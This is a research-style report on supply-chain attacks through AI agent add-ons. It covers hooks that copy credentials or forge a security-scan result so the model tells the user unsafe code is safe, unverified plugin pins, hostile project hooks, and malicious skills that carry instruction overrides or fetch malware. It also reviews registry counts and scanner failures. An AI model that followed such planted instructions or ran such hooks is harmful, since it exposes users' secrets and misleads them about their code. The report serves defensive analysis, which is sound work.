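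The first plugin offers an automated security audit. It also registers a hook that runs before tool calls, and installing the plugin activates the hook without asking the user separately. When the user asks for an audit and the model calls the plugin, the harness runs the hook, which searches the environment variables for names that suggest passwords or keys and copies their values to a temporary file. The plugin then returns a normal audit report. Nothing in the conversation looks wrong, because the command never passed through the model. The example stops short of theft, since the credentials stay on the machine. Because the hook is present from installation, the example illustrates an add-on that is malicious from the start rather than one that an update makes malicious.

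In the second example, the user asks for a security check of some source code. The tool finds two serious problems: code that could let an outsider run commands, and passwords written into the source. Before the model reads this result, a hook that runs after the tool call replaces it with a forged one that gives the status as "passed" with zero vulnerabilities. The model then tells the user that the code is safe.

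This second plugin is more worrying for buyers of safety tools. Its hook steals nothing and needs no network connection, so a monitor that watches for stolen data would not detect it. The harm comes later, when someone uses the faulty code. Reading the model's explanation carefully doesn't help, because the model is reasoning sensibly from a false report. Li and colleagues recommend that harnesses keep the original result and record every change to it. Claude Code already keeps the original in its telemetry.

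### Asking again about new hooks

Li and colleagues removed parts of HookPry one at a time to find out which ones the attack depends on. The baseline was the 92% success rate from the experiment with 50 targets. Success fell to zero when a new hook could not inherit the approval the user had given the plugin earlier.

The zero for this defence follows from an assumption and was not measured. The altered version assumes that the harness keeps the new hook from loading, and a hook that doesn't load can't do anything. The paper labels this result "structural". Another zero in the same comparison, for a version without the part that translates an attack into Claude Code's format, is also structural. The figure for a version without an optimised name and description, 75.6%, is an analytical estimate, according to the paper.

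The reasoning behind the zero success rate is still sound. The attack needs inherited approval, so a harness that doesn't pass approval on will stop it if the user rejects the new hook. HookPry didn't test whether users would reject it. If a hypothetical 60% of users approved the hook without reading the request, the success rate would fall from 92% to about 55%. People who installed a guard because they were tired of permission prompts may not read another one carefully.

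Requiring approval only for new hooks would not stop an attacker who hijacks a safety add-on, because the add-on already has a hook that runs before every tool call. The attacker could change only the script behind that hook, and the harness would not request approval. Datadog found the same gap in Codex's review step. Li and colleagues recommend binding the signature on a plugin's manifest, the file that declares its contents, to the code that the plugin actually runs, which would cover this case.

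### What three scanners caught

The last HookPry experiment tested whether security software could recognise the malicious plugins without running them. Li and colleagues prepared 40 malicious packages and 40 harmless ones with hooks on the same events, and removed names and comments that would have revealed which were malicious.

Microsoft Defender, an antivirus product, flagged none of the 40 malicious packages. Semgrep, which searches code for patterns, flagged 19 using five general rules. HookPolicy, a set of eight rules that the researchers wrote for hooks, flagged 20. Semgrep and HookPolicy flagged 18 of the same packages, so the three tools together caught 21 and missed 19 (47.5%).

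The test only scanned files, so Defender's score of zero is little evidence of how it would respond to the same attacks in progress. The two sets of rules were the researchers' own baselines, and a specialised commercial scanner might do better. The sample was also small, so HookPolicy's measured recall of 50% is consistent with a true recall of about 35% to 65%.

None of the tools flagged a harmless package. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for real safety add-ons, because the harmless packages were simple, low-risk ones the researchers made up. Real safety add-ons inspect commands, search for secrets and contact outside servers, so rules strict enough to catch HookPry's other 19 packages might well flag these add-ons too.

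### From a success rate to a yearly risk

HookPry's trials begin with the plugin installed and the hostile update accepted. Li and colleagues did study how a publisher might word a plugin's name and description to rank well in searches, but they state that this measures the opportunity to be found and not how many people install the plugin or take the update. To get from their results to q, three numbers have to come together:

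q = a · u · s

Here *a* is the chance that a hostile version of an add-on appears in a given year, *u* is the chance that a user installs that version before it is withdrawn, and *s* is the chance that the attack then works. HookPry is relevant only to *s*.

Suppose that a is 1% and u is 50%, both invented figures. With HookPry's overall rate of 77% for s, q is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.77, or about 0.39%, which is above the 0.3% limit in the earlier example. With Claude Code's 52.5%, q is about 0.26%, just below the limit, so the choice of harness could change the decision in this narrow case. But if a were 0.1%, q would be below 0.04% with either rate, and if a were 5%, q would be far above the limit with both. The most important number is therefore a, which no laboratory test measures, and evidence about it has to come from live registries and past incidents.

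Even as an estimate of s, the results are limited by artificial test conditions. The tests used made-up credentials, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their trials don't cover the range of operating systems, company policies and networks where plugins run. Attacks would probably succeed less often at a company that blocks unknown outgoing connections. They might succeed more often on a single developer's unrestricted laptop, particularly since a real hook that fails in one session can fire again in the next.

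The researchers notified the makers of all the affected harnesses and were still waiting for replies when they wrote the paper, so it doesn't report any fixes or vendors' views on whether this behaviour needs fixing.

### A pin that nobody checked

Pinning is the standard protection against a hostile update. For a plugin in a Git repository, the marketplace records a 40-character code that identifies the reviewed snapshot of the files, and the harness is supposed to install only that snapshot.

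On 17 September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI had left out the final step of this protection. They requested the pinned snapshot but did not check that the files they received matched it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could therefore deliver different code while the installation still appeared to match the pin. The repair is small, since the harness only has to compare what it has fetched with the pin and stop if the two differ (Constantin, *Plugin4Shell*, 2026).

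An attacker would need control of the repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) says this can happen when the author turns hostile, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository gets a new owner. Even if the marketplace is honest and its review is thorough, the user can still end up with code that nobody reviewed. For a safety add-on, this removes one of the few protections a careful organisation could add for itself.

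AIR Security calls the flaw "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to do anything. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) specifies that this applies when automatic plugin updates are on. Under Claude Code's current defaults, users of community and third-party marketplaces would have had to turn these updates on first.

The headline figure of "millions of agents affected" describes how widely people use these tools, not how many attacks took place. AIR Security notes that a marketplace could block one variant of the attack by, in effect, accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, which rejects the kind of repository this variant needs. Plugins already on GitHub should therefore have been safe from it. The restriction would not have stopped a different variant in Gemini CLI. AIR Security also sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, and says that customers who used them were not affected.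 None of this casts doubt on the flaw, which two vendors fixed, but probably far fewer users were exposed than ran the software.

According to Digital Matters' timeline, AIR Security found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June. Anthropic confirmed on 17 June that Claude Code version 2.1.179 fixed it. OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0, and AIR Security verified that fix on 12 August. Google replied on 4 August that it was retiring Gemini CLI and would not patch it. Digital Matters found no sign of a fix for Microsoft's GitHub Copilot when it checked on 27 September. At that time, GitHub's documentation still described a pinned plugin as immune to later changes in its repository.

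The companies told users little about the fixes. OpenAI's list of changes includes a line about verifying plugin versions, but none of the nine notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 mentions the problem. Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE number, the identifier public databases use for a vulnerability. Many organisations use those databases to decide which updates are urgent. Such an organisation could have kept an old version of Claude Code for months while believing that its pinned plugins could not change.

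### Hooks that arrive with a project

On 25 February 2026, nearly seven months before Plugin4Shell, the security company Check Point published another way for hostile hooks to reach users through a trusted channel. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) examined the settings that Claude Code reads from a project's own folder. AIR Security nevertheless describes Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem.

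Teams keep these settings in the project's repository so that everyone who downloads the project gets the same configuration. The settings can include hooks, such as one that stops the agent from changing sensitive files, so a team can share a guard without a plugin. But anyone who can commit changes to the repository can also alter the guard or add a hook that runs on every colleague's machine.

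Donenfeld and Vanunu tested a harmless hook that opened the calculator when a session began. A dialog first asked whether they trusted the folder and said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". They agreed, and the calculator opened at once. They had expected a second prompt before anything ran, because Claude Code shows one when the model proposes a shell command.

They found two related flaws. In the first, a project could configure tool servers and use certain settings to approve them in advance, so a server's start-up command ran before the user had time to read the trust dialog. In the second, a project could redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker's server. Claude Code sent its first requests before the user had answered the dialog, and each request included the user's API key, the credential for Anthropic's paid service. With that key, an attacker could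 run up charges and read and delete files that the user's colleagues had stored in the same workspace.

Anthropic fixed all three before Check Point published. The dates below come from Check Point, and the severity scores, on a scale of 0 to 10, come from ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026).

| Flaw | Severity | Reported | Fixed | What Anthropic changed |
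| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Project hooks run without separate approval | 8.7 | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | A clearer warning when the user opens the project |
| Project settings approve tool servers in advance (CVE-2025-59536) | 8.7 | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | No tool server starts before the user approves |
| Redirected traffic exposes the API key (CVE-2026-21852) | 5.3 | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | No requests before the user answers the trust dialog |

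Anthropic repaired the tool server and API key problems by changing what Claude Code does before the user agrees, but it addressed hooks by changing the warning that the user reads. Someone who trusts a project still approves all of its hooks with one decision, much as someone who installs a plugin does, although Anthropic told Check Point that it planned finer controls. A better warning is useful when the project comes from a stranger. It is much less useful when the user has worked on the project for a year and an attacker has just added a hook through a colleague's hijacked account.

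Anthropic's remedy for hooks is a dialog, so it also depends on the dialog working properly. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports a later regression in the dialog. Together with an inconsistency in how Claude Code applied settings, the regression let a downloaded project run code outside any sandbox after a single keypress. On automated build machines, where no one is present to read a warning, the code ran without a keypress.

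## Malicious add-ons observed in live registries

The formula for yearly risk still needs a value for *a*, the chance that a hostile version of an add-on appears in a given year. Nobody has measured that directly, but since January 2026 several groups have counted malicious skills in public registries. The share they found ranges from about 0.2% to about 17%. The high figures all come from ClawHub's early weeks, when one campaign flooded the registry.

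### The ClawHavoc campaign

Koi, which sells tools for controlling what software employees install, checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 (11.9%) were malicious (Koi, 2026). An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and Koi's researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 to one operation, which it named ClawHavoc. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) covered the audit on 3 February.

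The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking documentation and offered features such as summaries of YouTube videos or alerts about a cryptocurrency wallet. Their "Prerequisites" section listed a helper program to install first, which was malware. On Windows, it could record keystrokes. On Macs, it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys developers use to log in to servers. Trend Micro separately analysed a variant that spread through OpenClaw skills and found that it also took files from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders.

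The attack only required a person or an agent to follow the installation instructions. It did not need a hook or a flaw in OpenClaw. Such instructions are a poor warning sign, because the ClawGuard and Knox pages on ClawHub also consist largely of directions for installing software from somewhere else, and nothing suggests they are malicious.

The other six malicious skills worked differently. Three came with a fake authentication program. Two hid a backdoor in code that searched a prediction market as advertised, so anyone who tried them would have seen them work. One posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file to an outside address.

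OpenSourceMalware, which keeps records of malicious open-source software, tracked the same campaign by date. It counted 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February, when the registry had fewer than 3,000 entries. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824, or about 7.7% of the registry.

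### Counts from 0.2% to 17%

According to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, the antivirus company Bitdefender reported in early February that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed in the platform's first weeks carried malicious payloads. Those skills may not be representative of the whole registry. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 ClawHub skills, and its reviewers confirmed malicious payloads in 76 of them, or 1.9%.

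*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest figure and gives the most explicit definition. It classed a skill as malicious if the skill did at least one of six things: steal credentials, send out sensitive data, download and run outside code, abuse its privileges, manipulate the agent, or hide a function from its users. The skill also qualified only if its implementation pointed to intent rather than a mistake.

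In January 2026, researchers collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two registries that index skills from public GitHub repositories. They used pattern searches and a language model to identify 4,287 suspicious skills, then ran each one for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container with fake credentials. Of these, 762 triggered an alarm. Two reviewers independently examined all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection.

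*MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines code analysis with a language model and traces how data moves between a skill's files. The detector flagged 620 of 150,108 distinct skills from seven registries, and reviewers confirmed that 400 were malicious (0.27% of the total). ESET, another antivirus company, has scanned the largest set. The website Live in the Future reports that ESET had found over 3,000 malicious skills among nearly 900,000 since March 2026, or about 0.3%.

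In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub for testing scanners. They started from public reports of attacks, looked for other skills by the same accounts, and recovered deleted skills from repository histories. They also cite a report by the Chinese security company Antiy of 1,184 malicious uploads to ClawHub. Neither total shows how common malicious skills are, because neither comes with a matching count of harmless ones.

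| Who counted | Period | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | OpenClaw's first weeks | Those Bitdefender analysed | Carried malicious payloads | About 17% |
| Koi, first audit | Around 1 February 2026 | 2,857, all of ClawHub | 341, validated by a researcher | 11.9% |
| Koi, update | 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | About 7.7% |
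| Snyk | Early 2026 | 3,984 on ClawHub | 76, confirmed by reviewers | 1.9% |
| ESET, cited by Live in the Future | From March 2026 | Nearly 900,000 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | About March 2026 | 150,108 from seven registries | 400, confirmed by reviewers | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 from two registries | 157, confirmed by behaviour and reviewers | 0.16% |
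| Guo and colleagues | 2026 | No fixed set | 703, gathered from known attacks | None |

### Why the shares differ

A single campaign can account for most of the malicious skills found in a registry. Without ClawHavoc's 335 skills, Koi's first audit would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, which is almost the same as the academic counts. In Liu and colleagues' data, one publisher used a template to produce 85 of the 157 malicious skills, each imitating a different brand. Excluding that publisher lowers the malicious share from 0.16% to 0.07%. A percentage like Koi's therefore mostly reflects whether a prolific attacker was active in that registry that week.

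The share of skills confirmed as malicious also varies by registry. Using the same detector and reviewers, Wang and colleagues confirmed 230 malicious skills among 37,858 entries from ClawHub (0.61%) but only 7 among 30,789 from skills.sh (0.02%), a 27-fold difference in rate. Results can also differ between teams studying the same registry. On skills.rest, Liu and colleagues confirmed 21 of 25,187 skills as malicious (0.08%), while Wang and colleagues confirmed 58 of 9,643 (0.60%). The teams collected different parts of the registry at different times and used different methods, and readers can't tell from the papers how much each of these factors contributed to the gap.

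Counts differ even more when flagged skills are mistaken for malicious ones. Snyk found 76 malicious skills, 534 with at least one critical security issue, and 1,467 (36.8%) with an issue of any kind. Some issues, such as careless password handling, can come from honest authors. Wang and colleagues cite Snyk as documenting 1,467 malicious payloads, which is 19 times Snyk's count of malicious skills. Their own results show how much human review matters. Reviewers upheld 91% of the detector's flags on ClawHub but only 26% on the Skills Directory registry, where 72 of 97 flagged skills turned out not to be malicious.

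Some of these counts include skills that the registry no longer lists. Only 8 of Snyk's 76 malicious skills were still live on ClawHub when it published, which is 0.2% of the skills it scanned instead of 1.9%. Koi's 824 appears to be a running total that includes the first 341, which Koi had already reported to ClawHub for removal. Many of Guo and colleagues' 703 had left the registry before the researchers recovered them, so the 703 can't be treated as 1.1% of the more than 64,000 skills they say ClawHub lists.

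Copies inflate the totals further. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 known malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 remained after they removed identical copies. Counting every copy makes sense for measuring the risk to users, since each one is another chance to pick a malicious skill while browsing the registry. But the number of copies is a bad guide to the number of attackers, as two accounts published 569 of Guo and colleagues' 703 samples.

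The true share of malicious skills could also be higher than the careful studies suggest. Liu and colleagues sampled 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious, and judged that 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the short test. In an appendix, they call these skills "dormant malware". Taken literally, that label would add about 3,850 malicious skills and raise the share from 0.16% to about 4%.

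I would not take it literally, and the paper's headline results don't rely on a literal reading. Code that runs only under certain conditions is common in legitimate software. Liu and colleagues also report that most of the 605 skills that set off alarms in the container but failed the final review were harmless tools, which is hard to reconcile with a sample made up almost entirely of dormant malware. The 0.16% is best read as a minimum, and the true figure could be much higher.

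### How many pose as security tools

No one has published a count of malicious add-ons that pose as security tools. SlowMist, a blockchain security firm, lists "security checks" among the disguises malicious add-ons use. Koi's update of 16 February includes "fake security-scanning skills" among roughly 25 new categories of malicious skill, but doesn't say how many it found. The update added 483 skills across both old and new categories, so the fake scanners were probably a small minority.

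Koi's first audit allows a firmer answer because Koi named every malicious skill. None of the 341 names suggests a security tool. The largest groups were cryptocurrency tools (111), YouTube utilities (57), finance and social media tools (51), prediction market bots (34), misspellings of ClawHub's own name (29) and automatic updaters (28). These numbers are approximate, since Koi's categories add up to 345 rather than 341. The updaters come closest to posing as protection, since keeping software up to date is standard security advice.

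Liu and colleagues describe one clear case, a skill called AI Truthfulness Enforcer. It was presented as a safety tool but contained five separate sets of instructions for overriding the agent's rules, and its text described it as "unbypassable". They give it as an example and did not count how many skills were disguised this way, so one in 157 is a minimum. The 85 brand imitations used security language without being presented as security tools. Each included the line "Your credentials, your choice" but installed code from an outside server.

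Guo et al. and Wang et al. sorted their samples by what the attack does, such as stealing data or overriding instructions, rather than by what the skill claims to be. Guo et al. say only that Antiy's 1,184 uploads posed as legitimate plugins. Both teams have released their data, so another researcher could count the disguises fairly quickly.

Such a count might still be too low. In Liu and colleagues' review, the harmless skills that had been flagged included credential managers and security testing tools. Reviewers expect these tools to read secrets and probe the machine, so a malicious imitation that did only slightly more could pass as genuine.

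Fake scanners appeared about two weeks after Koi's audit. News of ClawHavoc had given OpenClaw users a good reason to look for a scanner, and Koi's own post recommended one, a skill called Clawdex that checks other skills against Koi's list. The attackers may have been responding to this demand, but the timing doesn't prove it.

### Protective claims and hooks

AI Truthfulness Enforcer worked through instructions, which gave it far less power than a hook would have given it. The research papers describe a few malicious skills that used hooks, but none posed as a safety tool.

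The most complete example is Hooks Automation, which Liu and colleagues found in the skillsmp.com collection. Its hooks in Claude Code monitored every action before it ran, sent the results to outside servers afterwards, and copied out the agent's memory at the end of each session. A legitimate remote audit logger could collect much of the same data, but its customers would know where the data went. Two other skills in the collection stayed inactive until they received a codeword through the hook system.

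Guo and colleagues describe a skill called project-init whose setup script added a hook to Claude Code's settings. The hook fetched and ran the attacker's code at the start of every new session, even if the user never used the skill again. Anyone who installed project-init as a set of instructions therefore also got a hook, so the distinction between skills and hooks is less dependable after installation than before.

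The disguise and the privileged access have both turned up in live registries, but these papers name no add-on that combined them. That is only mildly reassuring, because the surveys looked at skills and reveal least about the most powerful add-ons. Liu and colleagues left out tool servers, private repositories and the vendors' own collections, and no survey in the table counts plugins with hooks separately.

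### Skills that changed after installation

A survey examines a skill as it stands on one day, but in three cases from the summer of 2026, skills later changed or their repositories changed owners.

AIR Security planted the first add-on, a skill called brand-landingpage, as an experiment (The Hacker News, 2026). AIR presented it as a way for people without technical training to build web pages with Google's Stitch design tool. AIR got the skill accepted into a GitHub collection with 156 skills and around 36,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, so it appeared to share the collection's reputation. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram.

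The skill contained no malicious code of its own, as Constantin reported in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (2026). It told the agent to follow setup instructions on a web page that AIR controlled. The page at first led to Google's genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried judged the skill safe. Once many people had installed it, AIR rewrote the page to make agents download and run a script that only sent the user's email address to AIR. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents by this measure, some of them on corporate accounts. A publisher could do the same with a safety skill that fetches its rules or its list of known threats from a web page.

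AIR's second finding, SkillJacking, concerns skills that other people wrote. In its September post on Plugin4Shell, AIR Security says that 925 skills already in use "were hijacked out from under their maintainers" through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. This wording describes completed takeovers, not just vulnerable skills. But the post does not identify who took control, and it reports no harmful code reaching those agents. Without those details, the 925 cases are better evidence that repositories can change hands than that criminals used them.

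Criminals were certainly behind the third case. According to Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, attackers published look-alike skills for users of two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. The Paperclip skills gathered installs on skills.sh while they were still harmless. On 11 July the attackers added malicious code, and the skills kept trending for the rest of the month. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* lists the data the code directed agents to collect, including server keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and configuration files.

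Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names that the attackers had apparently reserved for later. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft's GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. This didn't delete copies already installed on users' machines, so users still had to remove those by hand.

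### Installs, agents and victims

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip family. Zenity warns that these counts do not represent separate users, and TechRadar reports that Zenity could not tell how many people fell victim. Someone who installed five of the skills, or one skill on five machines, could add five to the total. Some installs took place before 11 July, while the skills were still harmless. Of the people who received a malicious version, some never used it, and others used it on a machine with nothing worth stealing.

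Skill Vetter's ClawHub page shows about 52 downloads for every current installation. At that ratio, the Paperclip family's 1.7 million installs would correspond to roughly 33,000 current installations. ClawHub and skills.sh may count differently, so this figure is only illustrative.

AIR's figure of 26,000 is better evidence because each email address came from an agent that had followed the new instructions and run the script. The figure still depends on AIR's own records, and The Hacker News notes that nobody has confirmed it independently. AIR's later claim that it "seized control" of these agents overstates what the script did, though a criminal could have used the same step to run something much more harmful.

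A low install count can also understate how many people are affected, because one stolen cloud credential may expose the data of a whole company and its customers, including people who never installed the add-on.

### Who does the counting

Most of these figures come from companies that sell a remedy and so have a reason to make the problem look large. Koi ends its post by offering to show how its product would have caught ClawHavoc. AIR has its own marketplace to sell, and The Next Web notes that Zenity sells agent security and used its findings to promote a free scanning tool.

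The counts of malicious skills are fairly well supported. OpenSourceMalware and Trend Micro documented the ClawHub campaign separately from Koi, and two academic teams later recovered hundreds of malicious samples from the same registry. Although ESET sells security software, the malicious share it reported, about 0.3%, is close to the academic figures of 0.16% and 0.27%. Commercial figures about reach, such as AIR's 134,000 affected agents, deserve more doubt because outsiders can examine a malicious skill but not AIR's records.

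The academic teams have interests of their own, since each presents a detection method, and two members of Wang's team work for the technology company Ant Group. Their results also conflict. Liu and colleagues report that 99.6% of the skills their method marks as malicious really are. Wang and colleagues could retrieve only 57 of the 157 confirmed skills, and the published version of Liu and colleagues' scanner detected only 6 of those 57 again.

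That is a poor result, but it doesn't show that the other 51 were harmless. Some malicious skills behave maliciously only when the attacker's server responds, and those servers may have disappeared by then. The registries also removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them. Removal is limited evidence because deleting a suspicious skill takes little effort, but together with the two reviewers' agreement, it makes a large number of false accusations unlikely.

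### From a share of listings to a yearly chance

Suppose a user installs ten unfamiliar skills at random, and each has the same independent chance of being malicious. Based on the shares in the table, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill is about 1.6% at a rate of 0.16%, about 6% at Wang and colleagues' ClawHub rate of 0.61%, and about 72% at the 11.9% rate during the ClawHavoc flood. Real users don't choose at random, and preferring established publishers should lower the risk, since a handful of new accounts produced most of the malicious skills.

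The shares are a poor estimate of *a* for a well-known safety add-on, because its first version was probably harmless and the danger is that someone later hijacks it or its owner changes it. A survey in early July would have counted Zenity's Paperclip clones as harmless. To measure *a*, researchers would have to follow a fixed group of add-ons for a year and record how many became malicious.

A group of a few hundred add-ons could be enough. In the earlier example, with a 0.3% limit on q, a 50% chance of installing the hostile version and a 77% chance that the attack works, the guard is worth installing as long as a is below about 0.78%. If researchers followed 385 comparable safety add-ons for a year and none turned hostile, they could be about 95% confident that a was below that level, provided that the add-ons' risks were independent.

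## What registry checks and badges establish

Few people who install a guard can follow hundreds of add-ons for a year to see which ones turn hostile, so they rely on the registry and take a "verified" mark or a "Pass" on the add-on's page as a sign that someone has checked it. These checks vary widely. Confirming the publisher's identity does not show that the code is safe, and even a clean scan of the code does not cover later versions.

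### Five questions

A registry can try to answer five separate questions about an add-on:

1. Who is the publisher? A registry can confirm that an account controls a certain web domain or GitHub organisation or, more rarely, that it belongs to a particular person or company.
2. Which source produced the release? The answer is called provenance, a verifiable record that ties the released file to specific source code and a specific build process.
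3. What do the files contain? Scanners, language models or human reviewers read the code and instructions.
4. What does the add-on do when it runs? Someone has to run it in isolation and watch.
5. Does anyone check later versions, or look again at old ones?

An identity check does little against an add-on that is malicious from the start, because a criminal can open a genuine account. Provenance helps when a hijacker has stolen a publishing password but can't change the source repository, because a release built elsewhere will lack the usual record. If the rightful owner changes the add-on, the identity and provenance checks both pass, and only a review of the new version could reveal the change. Most unintentional defects will get past all five checks unless a test run happens to include the situation in which the guard fails.

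The table compares registries' practices on these questions. The ClawHub row is based on its 2026 documentation, and the row for Claude and Codex reflects the fixes made in summer 2026. The other rows describe rules in place by early 2026. Registries have been tightening these rules, so some details may have changed.

| Registry | Publisher | Source of the release | Contents | Behaviour when run | Later versions |
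| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| ClawHub | A GitHub account | Not among the audit's listed inputs | Several scanners and a language-model review | No test run among the listed inputs | Reviews each release |
| Claude and Codex plugin directories | Anthropic reserves the names of its own marketplaces; authors name their plugins | A pin to one snapshot of a repository, which both harnesses now verify | Depends on the marketplace | Not established; Codex asks the user to trust each hook | A pinned plugin needs a new pin |
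| Official MCP Registry | Control of a GitHub account or web domain | Checks that the package names the listed server | Leaves scanning to the registry that holds the package | Not established | Repeats the ownership check |
| npm | An account, with two-factor login for many publishers | Optional provenance record | Automated malware scans; no review before release | Not established | Same as for a first release |
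| PyPI | An account with two-factor login | Optional provenance record | No review before release; staff can quarantine reported projects | Not established | Same as for a first release |
| Open VSX | Optional proof that the publisher owns the name | Not established | Automated checks before release, announced in 2026 | Not established | Same as for a first release |
| Chrome Web Store | A developer account; a badge for publishers with a confirmed identity | Optional signing of uploads by the developer | Google reviews every submission | Not established | Google reviews updates and can re-examine published items |

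The official MCP Registry holds descriptions of tool servers, while the software itself is usually on npm, PyPI or a similar store. The registry leaves scanning to those stores, but npm and PyPI don't review packages before release. A user can therefore find a guard in the MCP Registry and install it from PyPI without anyone having read its code.

Google does more checking than most registries, but its store still gave a "Featured" badge to Urban VPN, an extension that collected its users' AI chats. Registry checks are weakest on behaviour, because running an add-on takes more effort than reading it, and a short run misses any behaviour that starts only after a trigger.

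### How ClawHub's checks developed

ClawHub had the most public failure and has since added the most checks. After the first wave of malicious skills, OpenClaw announced that every skill published there would be scanned by VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines. VirusTotal's Code Insight feature also summarises what a skill does, including what its written instructions would make an agent do. According to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*, a "malicious" verdict blocked the download, a "suspicious" one triggered a warning, and VirusTotal rescanned active skills daily. VPN Central also reports that OpenClaw called scanning one layer of defence and acknowledged that prompt injection could still get past it.

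ClawHub also built its own audit system, ClawScan. According to OpenClaw's *security audits*, it reviews each release using the skill's instructions, files and declared permissions, the results of other scanners, and context from the publisher. Importantly for safety add-ons, OpenClaw says ClawScan "does not treat a scary-looking capability as automatically malicious" but checks whether the publisher disclosed the capability and whether it fits the skill's stated purpose.

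VirusTotal's role seems to have shrunk. OpenClaw now describes VirusTotal's results as telemetry that does not replace ClawHub's own analysis, and says findings from simple pattern scans don't block an installation by themselves. An unofficial copy of ClawHub's moderation rules describes one exception: if the pattern scanner identifies a skill as malicious, ClawHub hides everything by that publisher until a moderator has reviewed it.

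On 1 June 2026, ClawHub announced a partnership with NVIDIA, whose SkillSpector tool now examines skills. NVIDIA is also working with OpenClaw to document what each skill does. Later that month, OpenClaw made the scanning program public (*ClawScan*, 2026). The program includes a profile that matches ClawHub's production setup, both the scanners and the language model that judges their findings. Outsiders can therefore measure how well ClawHub's checks work, which few registries allow, but attackers can also run the program on their skills before publishing them.

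### Five skills that stayed available

Unit 42 looked at ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were its main checks, and found five harmful skills that users could still download.

Two of them posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and installed software that steals data from Macs. They relied on a fake prerequisite, as ClawHavoc had in more than 300 skills, but used a new server and different malware. ClawHub's audit gave one a "Pass" and the other no verdict. This is probably the worst of the misses, since several security companies had publicly described the pattern months earlier.

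A third skill, omnicogg, kept its malicious content in a part of the package that many scanners don't process. VirusTotal's clean verdict was accurate only for what it had examined. The security company JFrog exposed the skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. Better scanning alone would not have fixed the problem, because someone also had to act on a public report.

The remaining two contained no malware in the usual sense. One, money-radar, gave financial advice and sent users to products through links that paid its publisher. It fetched the product list from an outside server at each use, so the publisher could change the advice after any review. The other, letssendit, had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency so that its operator could buy a new token cheaply before everyone else. An antivirus engine has no malicious code to match in either case, because the harm comes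 from who profits. A guard that was lenient with its publisher's business partners would be equally hard to find by scanning.

After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined or how many harmful ones ClawHub had blocked, so the five cases don't establish ClawHub's miss rate. Unit 42's parent company also sells protection against such skills, including Koi's product. The study ended before the NVIDIA partnership began, so it doesn't show whether the newer checks would have done better.

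### Registries that advertise checks

Wang and colleagues' survey gives a larger count. Of the 400 malicious skills they confirmed, 262 came from three registries that claim to check what they list: 230 from ClawHub, 25 from Skills Directory and 7 from skills.sh, which uses scanners from the companies Gen, Socket and Snyk. Wang and colleagues say nobody had disclosed these 262 before.

Registries that advertised checks did no better than those that didn't. Confirmed malicious skills made up about 0.26% of the 102,739 entries collected from the three registries that advertised checks. In the four that didn't, the same method confirmed 138 malicious skills among 62,039 entries, or 0.22%.

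The checks may still be useful. Nearly all of the 262 were on ClawHub, which attackers had singled out. Skills Directory and skills.sh together had 32 malicious skills among 64,881 entries, or about 0.05%. A survey of listed skills also can't count the malicious uploads that a registry rejected. When the paper appeared, the registries had not yet confirmed any of the 400.

More recent work suggests that the problem continued on ClawHub. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) reports 627 confirmed malicious skills in a snapshot of 66,157, a size the registry reached only well after scanning had begun.

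### How the scanners performed

A scanner's recall is the share of malicious items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Both are needed to judge a scanner. In the tests for MalSkillBench, a prompt-injection defence called Attention Tracker achieved 100% recall by flagging every skill, including the harmless ones.

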